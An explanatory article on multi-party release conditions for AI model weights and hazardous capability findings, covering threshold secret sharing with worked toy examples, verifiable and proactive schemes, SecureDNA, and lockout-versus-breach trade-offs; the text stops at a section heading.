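# Multi-party release conditions for hazardous AI capability findings and model weights

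## What is being guarded, and what it means to need several approvals

A multi-party release condition forbids anyone to open, use, pass on or publish something dangerous until several separate people or organisations agree. Similarly, a bank's safe-deposit box opens only when the customer's key and the bank's key are both turned. A key-holder is any person or body whose approval counts towards the condition, even if the "key" is only a vote. Cryptography, hardware or an office procedure that requires two signatures can enforce the rule. Secret sharing, one cryptographic method, splits a digital key into shares so that a set number of shares recover it and fewer reveal nothing.

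In artificial intelligence (AI), such a rule could cover model weights and hazardous findings. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model without its maker's safeguards. A hazardous finding is a result, method or dataset whose details would help someone cause serious harm. It can be about what a model can do, or it can be something a model discovered. Examples include a test showing that a model can guide a novice through part of a weapons project, and a model's discovery of a way to break a widely used form of encryption.

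Findings about what a model can do often come from dangerous capability evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's process. The developer picks tasks that stand in for real misuse, measures how well the model does on them, and sets a score above which misuse becomes possible and safeguards are necessary. An attacker gains little from the score alone, but can gain much more from the testers' method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more of a dangerous capability out of a model could be sensitive to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) raises the same concern about exchanges between government AI safety institutes. Sharing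 detailed methods would let more institutes run the tests, but a leak would help malicious actors bring out the capabilities being tested.

### Weights and knowledge under lock

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). At half a byte to two bytes per parameter, its weights take up roughly 1.4 to 5.6 terabytes, far too much for anyone to memorise or dictate. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, a thief cannot take more than that, whatever the method of attack. Such a cap also limits paying users, because the model's answers leave by the same route. The paper proposes compressing the answers, since text generally compresses better than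 weights do.

A developer can encrypt a file of this kind, keep it in one place and divide control of the key. Encryption has long protected data in storage and data moving across a network, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains, but a computer cannot ordinarily calculate with encrypted weights, so it has to decrypt them to run the model. On an unprotected server, the machine's operator, another tenant on it or someone with physical access could then read the weights in memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

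The usual way to protect weights while a model runs is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the memory of the graphics processor that runs the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that they do. *CloakLM* (2026) describes that memory as holding unencrypted weights behind access controls, because the chip needs them on every pass and encrypting them there would slow it too much. The difference matters fairly little for a release condition, because in both cases, once the key-holders approve, a particular machine is running the model and their control is limited by the controls on that machine.

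Knowledge is harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, compares the two problems. It covers the know-how for building AI models, which it calls algorithmic insights, rather than findings about what a model can do. Applying its conclusions to hazardous findings is therefore an analogy, but a close one where the argument depends on the form that knowledge takes. A single employee can memorise an idea that fits in a few lines and leave with it. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, and the report notes that such insights lack the "size defense" that weights have. The same training recipe may also exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories,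 so securing one copy does not protect the others.

This changes what a defender can ask for. RAND's earlier framework for weights, from 2024, has five levels of security, and from the second level upwards weights are stored only on servers, not laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone could isolate insights so completely. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 ways of attacking weights in the 2024 work. The 2026 report identifies 44 ways of getting at insights, and the six additions exist mainly because people can tell each other things. Its central defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole of a secret. The requirement that two people take part in access to the most sensitive insights starts only at the fourth level, which is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading state intelligence agencies. These judgements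 come from twenty specialists and a literature scan, so they show how security professionals see the problem but not how often such leaks happen.

In one respect, the analogy understates the danger of a finding. Stolen weights can be used at once, whereas a stolen training recipe is of little use to anyone without computing power, data and engineers. A hazardous finding may need none of these. If it is a way of prompting a model, anyone with access to a suitable model can try it the same day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves single out cheap techniques of this sort, which could let small teams or even individuals amplify the abilities of publicly available models.

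Someone else may make the same finding. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it consumed, and that a chain reaction and a huge explosion might follow. Rotblat at first resolved to tell no one, but he assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and they were. In AI, others may make the same finding soon after the first. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that models with downloadable weights can handle tasks as long as those closed models handle about four months later. That figure concerns general ability, and a particular dangerous skill could arrive sooner or later. Still, a lock on a finding about a closed model probably keeps it from others for months, while a lock on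 the weights themselves can hold for as long as nobody steals them.

### Looking, using, passing on and publishing

"Release" can mean several acts, and a release condition has to specify which of them it governs. The acts differ most in whether anyone can reverse them.

| Act | With model weights | With a hazardous finding | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | Inspecting the model on a locked-down machine | Reading the report | Weights: yes, by ending the session, if no copy has left. Finding: no, because the reader remembers it |
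| Using | Running the model | Repeating the test, or building a defence from it | Key-holders may be able to stop further use, but cannot recall what it has already produced |
| Passing to a named party | Sending a copy to a partner or a government | Sending the report, or briefing someone on it | In part: the recipient can delete its copies, but others must trust that it did |
| Publishing | Posting the file for download | Printing the details | No |

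For weights, the important distinction is between using the model and passing on the weights, because many people can use a model remotely without receiving a copy. Access to a finding has to be controlled before anyone reads it. A rule that lets ten people read a document but forbids them to repeat it relies on the discretion of all ten, which cryptography can't replace.

Developers and researchers also treat these acts separately in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that aims to pass information, possibly including evaluation results, to government authorities when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. The developer does not promise to publish that information. The evaluation scores the commitment on sharing results at 50 percent, noting that the developer keeps discretion over what it sends.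 Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the general lessons of risk models widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, allows a third party to examine and attest to details that are too hazardous to publish. A single document can therefore have several release conditions, such as a loose one for its summary and a strict one for its methods.

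### One report, three key-holders

In an invented example, a lab tests a new model, and an outside evaluator confirms that the model, when prompted in a certain way, can guide a non-specialist through a difficult step in producing a dangerous pathogen. The lab and the evaluator write one evaluation report. Its summary describes the ability and how serious it is, and its appendix contains the prompts and the model's answers. They encrypt the appendix and divide control of it among three key-holders: the lab, the evaluator, and a government office.

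They choose a 2-of-3 threshold, so any two of them can open the appendix but one alone cannot. A k-of-n threshold means that any k of the n key-holders are enough and fewer are not. Under 1-of-3, any of them could open it without the others' agreement. Under 3-of-3, each would have a veto, the power to block a decision alone. A rule can also give only one party a veto. If it required two approvals, one of them from the government office, the office could block every request, while the lab and the evaluator could block a request only by refusing together.

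A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part, however they vote, for a decision to be possible or valid. Suppose the three agree that two votes are enough to approve a request but that all three must attend the meeting. The threshold is still two, but an evaluator can now block any request by not attending.

The default outcome is what happens if no decision is made. The appendix might stay locked until two key-holders say yes, so a key-holder who opposes release only has to stop answering messages. Or the agreement might require that the appendix go to the national health agency after ninety days without a decision, in which case not answering helps those who want release. The default can differ between acts, and there is a fair case for making it stricter for acts that are harder to reverse. For example, the summary could go to the health agency automatically, while publication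 of the appendix always requires an explicit yes.

### Safety against speed

Bostrom and colleagues argue that honest error is a reason not to leave the decision to whoever knows the material best. They imagine scientists who accidentally make an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. In the paper's model, everyone wants the common good, but everyone's estimate of the benefit is a little off. If an action is actually harmful by an amount equal to the typical size of one person's error, one person judging alone would go ahead about 16 percent of the time. With four people who are each free to act, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and it keeps rising as the group grows.

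The historical support for this is thin. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and people who acted without permission have sometimes been right. But the model's argument is stronger when an action is irreversible, so it supports a demanding rule for publishing a document better than it supports one for each viewing. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which any member can block a good action. Their examples include committees that cannot proceed unless everyone attends, and the veto of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

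The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) modeled both errors together in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. Each of n members judges a proposal, and it passes if at least k approve. Raising k lets through fewer bad proposals but also rejects more good ones. Suppose each key-holder in the example would approve 90 percent of rightful requests and 10 percent of wrongful ones, independently of the others. A 2-of-3 rule then passes about 97 percent of rightful requests and 3 percent of wrongful ones. A 3-of-3 rule passes only 0.1 percent of wrongful requests, but also only 73 percent of rightful ones. Each additional required approver also takes more time, because there is another person to find, brief and persuade.

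So each added approver makes wrongful release harder and rightful release slower, if that person's consent is required on top of the existing approvals. Adding a fourth key-holder while still requiring only two approvals has the opposite effect, because more pairs of people can approve a release. In the same example, wrongful releases rise from about 3 percent to about 5 percent.

The arithmetic assumes that every key-holder turns up, judges honestly and judges alone. Real arrangements can fail on each count:

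- **No meeting:** the government office never names an official to hold its share, or the evaluator loses its own, and the required approvals cannot come together.
- **Deadlock:** the approvers are present but cannot reach the required number of votes. Under 3-of-3, the lab and the evaluator want to warn vaccine makers and the office will not agree.
- **Capture:** an outsider, or one party, controls how a key-holder acts. A thief might deceive the evaluator's staff with a forged request, or the lab might become the evaluator's only paying client.
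- **Collusion:** enough key-holders secretly agree among themselves to do what the rule was meant to prevent, as when the lab and the evaluator open the appendix together and tell the office nothing.

If the appendix is locked by default, it stays locked when vaccine makers need it if the keyholders don't meet or can't agree. Collusion opens it when it should stay locked, and capture can cause either failure, depending on what the captor wants. Requiring 3-of-3 approvals instead of 2-of-3 would stop the lab and the evaluator from secretly agreeing to open it, but one lost key could then lock it permanently.

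## Splitting a key so that no one person can use it

The lab, the evaluator and the government office can enforce their 2-of-3 rule by encrypting the file and each holding a piece of the key that is useless alone. If the rule were only written into a contract, whoever keeps the file could still break it.

Cutting the key into pieces is a poor way to divide control of it. Encryption keys are often 256 bits (zeros or ones) long. If the lab held the first 128 bits and the evaluator held the rest, each would have only half the key left to guess, and losing either half would lock the file permanently. Giving each party a full copy would protect against loss, but either could then open the file alone.

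Padlocks can, in principle, split access among several people. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, because each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a lock that those five cannot open and every other scientist can. Shamir's scheme needs only one number per person.

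### The scheme worked by hand

For a 2-of-3 rule, the person who sets up the scheme, known as the dealer, draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each of the three key-holders one point on it. Because two points determine a line, any two key-holders can redraw it and read off the secret, but one alone cannot. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, and for a threshold of k, a curve that takes k points to determine.

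The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Suppose the secret is 11 and the prime is 17. The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 16, and gets 3. The line is then f(x) = 11 + 3x, and the shares are:

- **Lab:** f(1) = 14, so its point is (1, 14).
- **Evaluator:** f(2) = 17, which leaves remainder 0, so its point is (2, 0).
- **Government office:** f(3) = 20, which leaves remainder 3, so its point is (3, 3).

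Now the lab and the office want to recover the secret. From the lab's point to the office's, the height changes by 3 − 14 = −11, which is the same as 6 modulo 17. The points are two steps apart, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. One step back from the lab's point, the height is 14 − 3 = 11, which is the secret.

The lab alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 14). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 14; if it were 5, the slope would be 9; and if it were 16, the slope would be 15. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Even with unlimited computing power, the lab could guess the secret no better than a stranger could.

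Without the remainders, the evaluator's share would have been 17, and since twice any slope is even, the evaluator could have concluded that the secret is odd. Real systems use the same method with a prime larger than any possible key.

Shamir had in mind groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and the scheme can give them unequal power. In one of the paper's examples, a company president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, and any three shares can sign a cheque. Unequal shares can also produce the rule under which only the government office has a veto. The dealer sets the threshold at three shares and gives the office two, the lab one and the evaluator one. The office then needs either of the other parties to reach the threshold, while the lab and the evaluator together hold only two shares. The mathematics does not determine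 how many key-holders to have or how many to require.

### Large files

In Shamir's scheme, each share is about as large as the secret, so splitting a model's weights directly would give every key-holder a file about as big as the weights. The usual approach is therefore to encrypt the weights or the report with an ordinary cipher and split only the 32-byte key.

The encrypted file can then sit on any server, with as many backups as its owner likes, because a thief who copies it can't read it. Encryption is a little weaker than secret sharing, since no amount of computing power can extract the secret from too few shares, but someone might find a way to break the cipher. For a well-studied cipher, that is probably a small concern compared with the unencrypted copies of the weights held by the lab that trained the model and on every machine that ran it. Unless the lab deletes those copies,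 anyone with access to one can use the weights without going through the three key-holders, and the evaluator and the office have to take the deletion largely on trust.

### A dealer who cheats, and doing without one

Shamir's scheme assumes an honest dealer. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, points out that a dishonest dealer can hand out shares that do not lie on one line. Different pairs of key-holders then recover different secrets, and they may not notice until they try to open the file. If the lab is the dealer and would prefer that nobody read the appendix, it could appear to cooperate while making sure that the key-holders can never open it.

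Feldman's remedy lets each key-holder check its own share. The dealer encrypts the numbers that define the line, using a method that preserves sums, and publishes the results. A toy version uses powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps. The dealer publishes 8¹¹ = 23 for the secret and 8³ = 100 for the slope. The lab, whose share is 14, computes 8¹⁴ = 34. It compares this with 23 × 100 = 2,300, which also leaves a remainder of 34 when divided by 103, so the share is good. If the dealer had given the office 5 instead of 3, the office would have computed 8⁵ = 14, but the published numbers would have given 100. When the group opens the file, the same check exposes any key-holder who hands in a false share.

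With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 23 to 11 by trying all the powers. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do it. In Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, secrecy does not depend on that difficulty, so a group with too few key-holders again learns nothing about the key, whatever its computing power. Neither method checks what is in the file. A lab could issue valid shares of a key that opens a blank document, so someone else has to watch the encryption or compare the contents.

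An honest dealer is still a weak point, because the dealer has seen the whole key. Pedersen also shows how a group can choose a secret together, with no dealer. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe in *REACTIVE* how this works in voting systems, where several trustees must cooperate to decrypt the votes. Each key-holder deals shares of its own random secret to the others, keeps one share, and adds it to the shares it receives. Suppose the lab picks the line 4 + x, the evaluator 9 + 7x and the office 15 + 12x. The lab's final share, at x = 1, is 5 + 16 + 10 = 31, or 14 modulo 17. The joint secret, which none of them has computed, is 4 + 9 + 15 = 28, or 11.

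Each of them also publishes 8 raised to its own secret, modulo 103. The published values are 79, 76 and 66, and their product modulo 103 is 23, which is the group's public key. Anyone can use this key to encrypt material to the group, but it does not let them decrypt that material.

The order in which they publish can matter. Suppose the office waits until it has seen 79 and 76, whose product is 30. It then publishes 9, because 30 × 9 gives 64. Since 64 is 8², the office knows that the secret behind the joint key is 2. The other two would catch this under a 2-of-3 rule, because they receive enough of the office's shares to test them properly, but they would not catch it under a 3-of-3 rule. Benaloh and colleagues found this flaw in one of the few published protocols of this kind for elections. Belenios, a voting system that cites the protocol, avoids the flaw only because its software requires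 an additional proof from each trustee. The standard repairs are to make everyone commit to a number before anyone reveals one, or to make each party prove that it knows the secret behind the number it publishes.

### Shares that leak slowly

Weights and findings may stay dangerous for years, so an attacker who needs two shares could steal one from the lab and, much later, the other from the evaluator. Shamir noted that a dealer can change all the shares without changing the secret. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) turned this into a procedure that the key-holders carry out periodically, so that an attacker has to steal enough shares to reach the threshold within a single period.

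Benaloh and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to add shares of zero. In the worked example, the key-holders might add the line 5x, which is 0 at the vertical axis. The shares 14, 0 and 3 then become 2, 10 and 1, and any two of the new shares still give 11. A thief who took the lab's old share, 14, and later takes the office's new one, 1, gets a slope of 2 and the wrong secret, 12. Each key-holder contributes part of the added line, so no one knows all of it.

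Refreshing the shares works only if the key-holders destroy their old ones, including any in backups. If two shares from the same period have already leaked, a refresh comes too late. Encrypting the file again under a new key would also make old shares useless against the new version, but unlike a refresh, which changes only the shares, it requires someone to open the file. Any copy of the old version would still open with the old key.

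### Using a key that nobody assembles

Even with all these refinements, the whole key exists briefly on one machine when two key-holders combine their shares. Shamir's cheque-signing device makes a temporary copy of the company's signing key and later destroys it. Someone who has tampered with the device can steal the key during a single legitimate signing.

Threshold cryptography keeps the key split even during computation, according to *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, the project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each key-holder uses its share to do part of the calculation, and someone combines the partial results.

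In the toy example, suppose the group has to raise 14 to the power of its secret, modulo 103. The lab raises 14 to its share and gets 64, and the office does the same and gets 66. Whoever combines the results computes 64¹⁰ × 66⁸, which comes to 79. This equals 14¹¹, but neither the lab nor the office has learned that the secret is 11. The exponents 10 and 8 depend only on which two key-holders took part, and they work because 10 × 14 + 8 × 3 = 164, which is 11 modulo 17. Several common decryption and signing methods raise a number to a secret power, so a group can decrypt or sign in this way.

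The gain is modest for a single guarded file. The group would use its shared private key to decrypt the file's own key, but both the file key and the file would then appear whole on the machine that opens the file. The benefit is larger for a lab that guards a hundred reports under one shared private key, because opening one report does not expose the other ninety-nine. Threshold signing suits a different setup, in which a machine loads the weights only with a valid signature from the group. The signature has the same format as an ordinary one, so existing software can check it.

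Shamir's scheme is nearly half a century old, but many of the threshold methods are recent. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask researchers to submit designs for public analysis. Submitters must prove that their schemes withstand participants who break the rules, and must discuss how to recover when an attacker moves from one key-holder to the next. After three rounds of preview talks, the last in October 2026, NIST lists 60 entries and has yet to confirm deadlines for the full submissions. For now, NIST aims to build a body of reference material, and any standards would come later. An organisation that wants to split control of weights today can use well-understood secret sharing, but it would be an early adopter if it used threshold versions of newer algorithms, including those meant to resist quantum computers.

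### SecureDNA

SecureDNA, a system already in use, uses several key servers together to compare DNA orders with a list of hazardous sequences while keeping both private. Companies that make DNA to order want to refuse sequences from dangerous pathogens, but their customers regard their orders as trade secrets. The list is also sensitive, since it could point an attacker to new threats or help one evade the screening. The SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland launched the system in late 2022, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes it.

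The company's software cuts an order into short fragments and turns each into a number. It then scrambles the numbers with a secret key and compares them with a list scrambled in the same way. The key is needed because the fragments are so short that, if the scrambling used a fixed public method, anyone could scramble every possible fragment and look up the answers. SecureDNA divides the key among several keyservers with Shamir's scheme, which the paper illustrates with a 3-of-5 threshold.

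A query uses the calculation from the previous example. Suppose a fragment's number is 14. The company disguises it by raising it to a random power, say 2, which gives 93. The keyservers receive only 93. Together they raise it to the secret power 11, each using its share, and get 61. The company then undoes its disguise and gets 79, which is 14¹¹. It sends 79 to a database of hazards scrambled the same way, and the database reports whether there is a match.

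| Party | What it sees | What it cannot learn alone |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | The order, its scrambled fragments and the verdict | The key, or the rest of the hazard list, provided the limits on queries hold |
| One keyserver | Disguised numbers, and the credentials that come with a request | The order, its scrambled form, the verdict, the hazard list or the whole key |
| Hazard database | Scrambled fragments, scrambled hazards, which of them match, and the order's length | The DNA in a harmless order, or the hazards in readable form |

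If enough keyservers conspired and had the scrambled fragments, they could try every possible fragment and uncover both the orders and the list. The keyservers limit how many queries a company can make, since otherwise it could discover the list by guessing.

Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 67 million base pairs of DNA from providers in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41 percent of the genes, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. Screening an order of typical length took less time than loading most web pages. A service can therefore split a key among several servers and still be fast, at least when the servers respond automatically.

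Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined the software as outside reviewers in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. They did not break the cryptography, but they found that the software lacked two refinements specified in the design. One central party still generated the key before splitting it, although the design called for the servers to generate it jointly, and the software did not periodically refresh the shares. SecureDNA's developers replied that a future update would fix the key generation, and that they could replace the key and rebuild the database instead of refreshing shares.

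The analysis also found a fault in how the servers identified clients. A corrupt keyserver could pose as an honest DNA company and use up its query allowance to probe the hazard list. Sherman and colleagues rate the risk as low, partly because SecureDNA monitors for unusual traffic, and version 1.1.0 fixed the fault with a change of about five lines. The servers' independence deserves the same scrutiny, because SecureDNA itself operated both the keyservers and the database in the 2024 performance tests. That arrangement is enough to measure speed but gives little protection against a dishonest operator.

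The nearest AI equivalent to SecureDNA would be a register of dangerous prompts. A developer could check whether a prompt is on the register without revealing the prompt or seeing the list. SecureDNA looks for exact matches, so its makers add predicted variants of the hazards to the list in advance to catch altered sequences. That would be harder for prompts, because there are far more ways to reword a prompt than to alter a short stretch of DNA without losing its function. The method also doesn't extend easily to model weights, since it only checks whether an item is on a list, whereas running a model takes an enormous calculation on the weights themselves.

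The SecureDNA paper also sketches a release condition. Providers would store scrambled records of past orders. Trusted parties would hold shares of the old keys and release them only after a catastrophe, so investigators could check old orders against a newly discovered threat.

### After the first opening

SecureDNA keeps its hazard list scrambled when a company queries it, but people who use an appendix or a set of weights need the decrypted contents. Once two key-holders have lawfully opened the appendix, whoever reads it can photograph the screen. Someone with the decrypted weights can copy them to a drive. The threshold still protects the encrypted version, but it gives the key-holders no control over the copy. Opening the file inside a secure enclave can reduce this risk for weights, and there are ways to trace a leaked share to its holder, but secret sharing itself provides neither.

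Recovering the key also does not prove that the shares' owners made a sound decision. The lab's and the office's shares give 11 whether their owners debated the request for a week, fell for a forged email or had the shares stolen. Any other pair of shares also gives 11, so the recovered key does not show who approved the request. If the group wants a record of names and reasons, it has to keep one separately.

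In elections, trustees can follow a key-splitting protocol correctly while exercising little judgement of their own. Benaloh and colleagues observe that trustees rarely have the expertise or independent equipment they are assumed to have in theory, and often press the buttons they are told to press. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, the trustees were ordinary citizens using devices and software that others had provided. After they generated the keys, the devices and thumb drives with backup copies of the keys went into safes under the election administrator's control. Benaloh and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would notice if a curious authority asked the trustees for additional decryptions. An AI lab that supplied the other key-holders with their software and stored their backups would put them in much the same position.

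Readers cannot forget a hazardous finding, so the lab and its partners can limit what each reader sees by encrypting each part of the appendix under its own key. A vaccine maker who needs to know which step of the process the model helped with could then read that part while the prompts stay encrypted.

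## How many key-holders, and how many must agree

Secret sharing works with any threshold, so the lab, the evaluator and the government office still have to choose how many key-holders must agree. A higher threshold makes breaches rarer, because an attacker or a dishonest group has to control more key-holders to open material that should stay shut. It also makes lockouts more common, in which too few key-holders are available to open material that should be opened.

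### Lockout and breach

Suppose that each key-holder is unavailable with probability u when a request arrives, perhaps through illness or a lost share, and compromised with probability c. Suppose also, for now, that the key-holders' failures are independent, so that one person's absence or corruption makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that i particular key-holders are available and the other n − i are not is (1 − u)ⁱ uⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) different groups of i people among n, so the chance that exactly i are available is C(n, i) times as large. Adding up the cases that count as failures gives two sums:

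- **Lockout** (fewer than k available): the sum of C(n, i) (1 − u)ⁱ uⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k − 1.
- **Breach** (k or more compromised): the sum of C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from k to n.

This example uses invented figures of 5 percent for u and 2 percent for c. Under 2-of-3, a lockout happens if only one key-holder is available (3 × 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.7125 percent) or none is (0.05³ = 0.0125 percent), for a total of about 0.73 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other rules, and its last column adds a cause that compromises every key-holder at once.

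| Rule | Lockout | Breach | Breach with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 0.01% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% | 1.12% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% | 1.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.38% | 1.38% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 1.008% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.00008% | 1.0001% |

If every key-holder must agree, one lost key can block a release. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election because it needed the keys of all three trustees and one had lost theirs.

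A 3-of-5 rule leads to fewer lockouts and fewer breaches than a 2-of-3 rule, because it takes three absent key-holders to lock the file, or three compromised ones to open it, instead of two. Five people form ten possible trios, compared with three possible pairs among three people, but a third absence has only a 5 percent chance, so a given trio is 20 times less likely to be absent than a given pair. Overall, lockouts fall roughly sixfold. Breaches fall roughly fifteenfold, because the chance of a third compromise is only 2 percent. Shamir recommended setting n = 2k − 1, where any k of the n shares recover the key, because the key survives the loss of k − 1 shares and stays secret even if thieves take k − 1 of the rest.

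The formulas omit a risk of leaks that comes with this improvement. Key-holders can approve the use of model weights without seeing them, but they may have to read a hazardous finding to judge whether to release it. Each additional reader can then leak it alone, whatever the threshold.

### Causes that strike everyone at once

The weakest assumption here is that key-holders are compromised independently. They may share an employer, run the same software or answer to the same government. If there is a 1 percent chance that one such shared cause compromises all of them, the total chance of a breach is 1 percent plus 99 percent of the figure in the table's third column. No threshold can bring that total below 1 percent, and moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts it by only a tenth. In 2025, thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving several signers through the same wallet software.

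Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of it, since reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate how often a single cause disables several components in American plants. For one type of pump failure, about 1.1 percent of failures in a pair disable both pumps. Even at that rate, shared causes account for most of the risk of losing both. If at least one pump fails in 1 of every 1,000 attempts to use the pair, both fail about once in 100,000 attempts. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail about once in 4 million attempts.

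The share also depends on the cause. For the same pumps, it rises to about 3.5 percent when the trouble comes from the surroundings, such as heat, vibration or debris. Nobody is trying to make the pumps fail, but a thief who wants a set of weights will look for whatever the key-holders have in common, so the share for key-holders could well be higher.

People who work separately can also make the same honest mistake. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer, on the assumption that different teams will make different errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked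 from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million test cases, with a well-tested reference program supplying the right answers.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities shared failures, and about half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do.

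Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covers one small program written by students and concludes only that voting may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the entry tests. At least two of them failed together in 429 cases, compared with a predicted 115. Changing the AI model or the programming language did not remove the overlap.

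Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a trio could usually outvote. The worst trios still failed 419 times per million because two of their members were wrong together. Key-holders probably follow the same pattern, although unlike the programs they can question one another. A threshold protects well against one careless or corrupt person but poorly against a misleading safety summary that everyone reads.

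The independence of key-holders is hard to check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence when failure rates are extremely low. A 3-of-5 rule with a 0.008 percent chance of a breach would fail in about one group in 13,000, and there will never be that many groups guarding AI weights to observe.

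### One approval from each class

Choosing key-holders who have little in common protects better against a single cause compromising several of them than adding more key-holders does. Suppose the lab, the evaluator and the government office each appoint two people. Under a 3-of-6 rule, someone who takes over the lab has two approvals and needs only one more. The parties could instead require one approval from each organisation. If an attacker has a separate 1 percent chance of taking over each organisation, on top of the 2 percent for each person, the chance of a breach is about 0.27 percent under 3-of-6 and 0.012 percent under the one-from-each rule. But the one-from-each rule raises the chance of a lockout from about 0.009 percent to 0.75 percent and gives each organisation a veto. A flaw in software that all three use would defeat both rules.

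*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) describes a treaty under which two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team must agree before some action, and extra Americans cannot replace a missing Russian. A simple way to enforce such a rule is to write the key as a sum, such as the 4, 9 and 15 that made up the toy key, and give each group one of the numbers. If a group needs two approvals, Shamir's method can split its number among its members.

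Weighted shares, which give some people more than one share, cannot produce the one-from-each rule. Any trio with one person from each organisation must reach the threshold. The six people can be split into two such trios, so together they hold at least twice the threshold number of shares. If they are instead split into one group with both lab people and one evaluator, and another with the other evaluator and both office people, at least one group must reach the threshold, although neither includes all three organisations.

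Weighted shares suit a hierarchy. Simmons describes a bank vault that two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can open, and argues that one vice-president and two tellers should be able to open it too. A threshold of six shares, with three for each vice-president and two for each teller, allows all three combinations. Simmons objects that weighted schemes make the most senior people protect the most secret data, and prefers methods that give everyone the same amount.

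Weighting can also make a rule more prone to lockouts. With the 5 and 2 percent figures, the split that gives only the government office a veto reduces breaches from 0.12 to 0.08 percent compared with 2-of-3, but raises lockouts from 0.73 to 5.2 percent. The parties may still want the office to have a veto for reasons of legitimacy, but the security gain is too small to justify the extra lockouts.

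### The cost of delay and the cost of a leak

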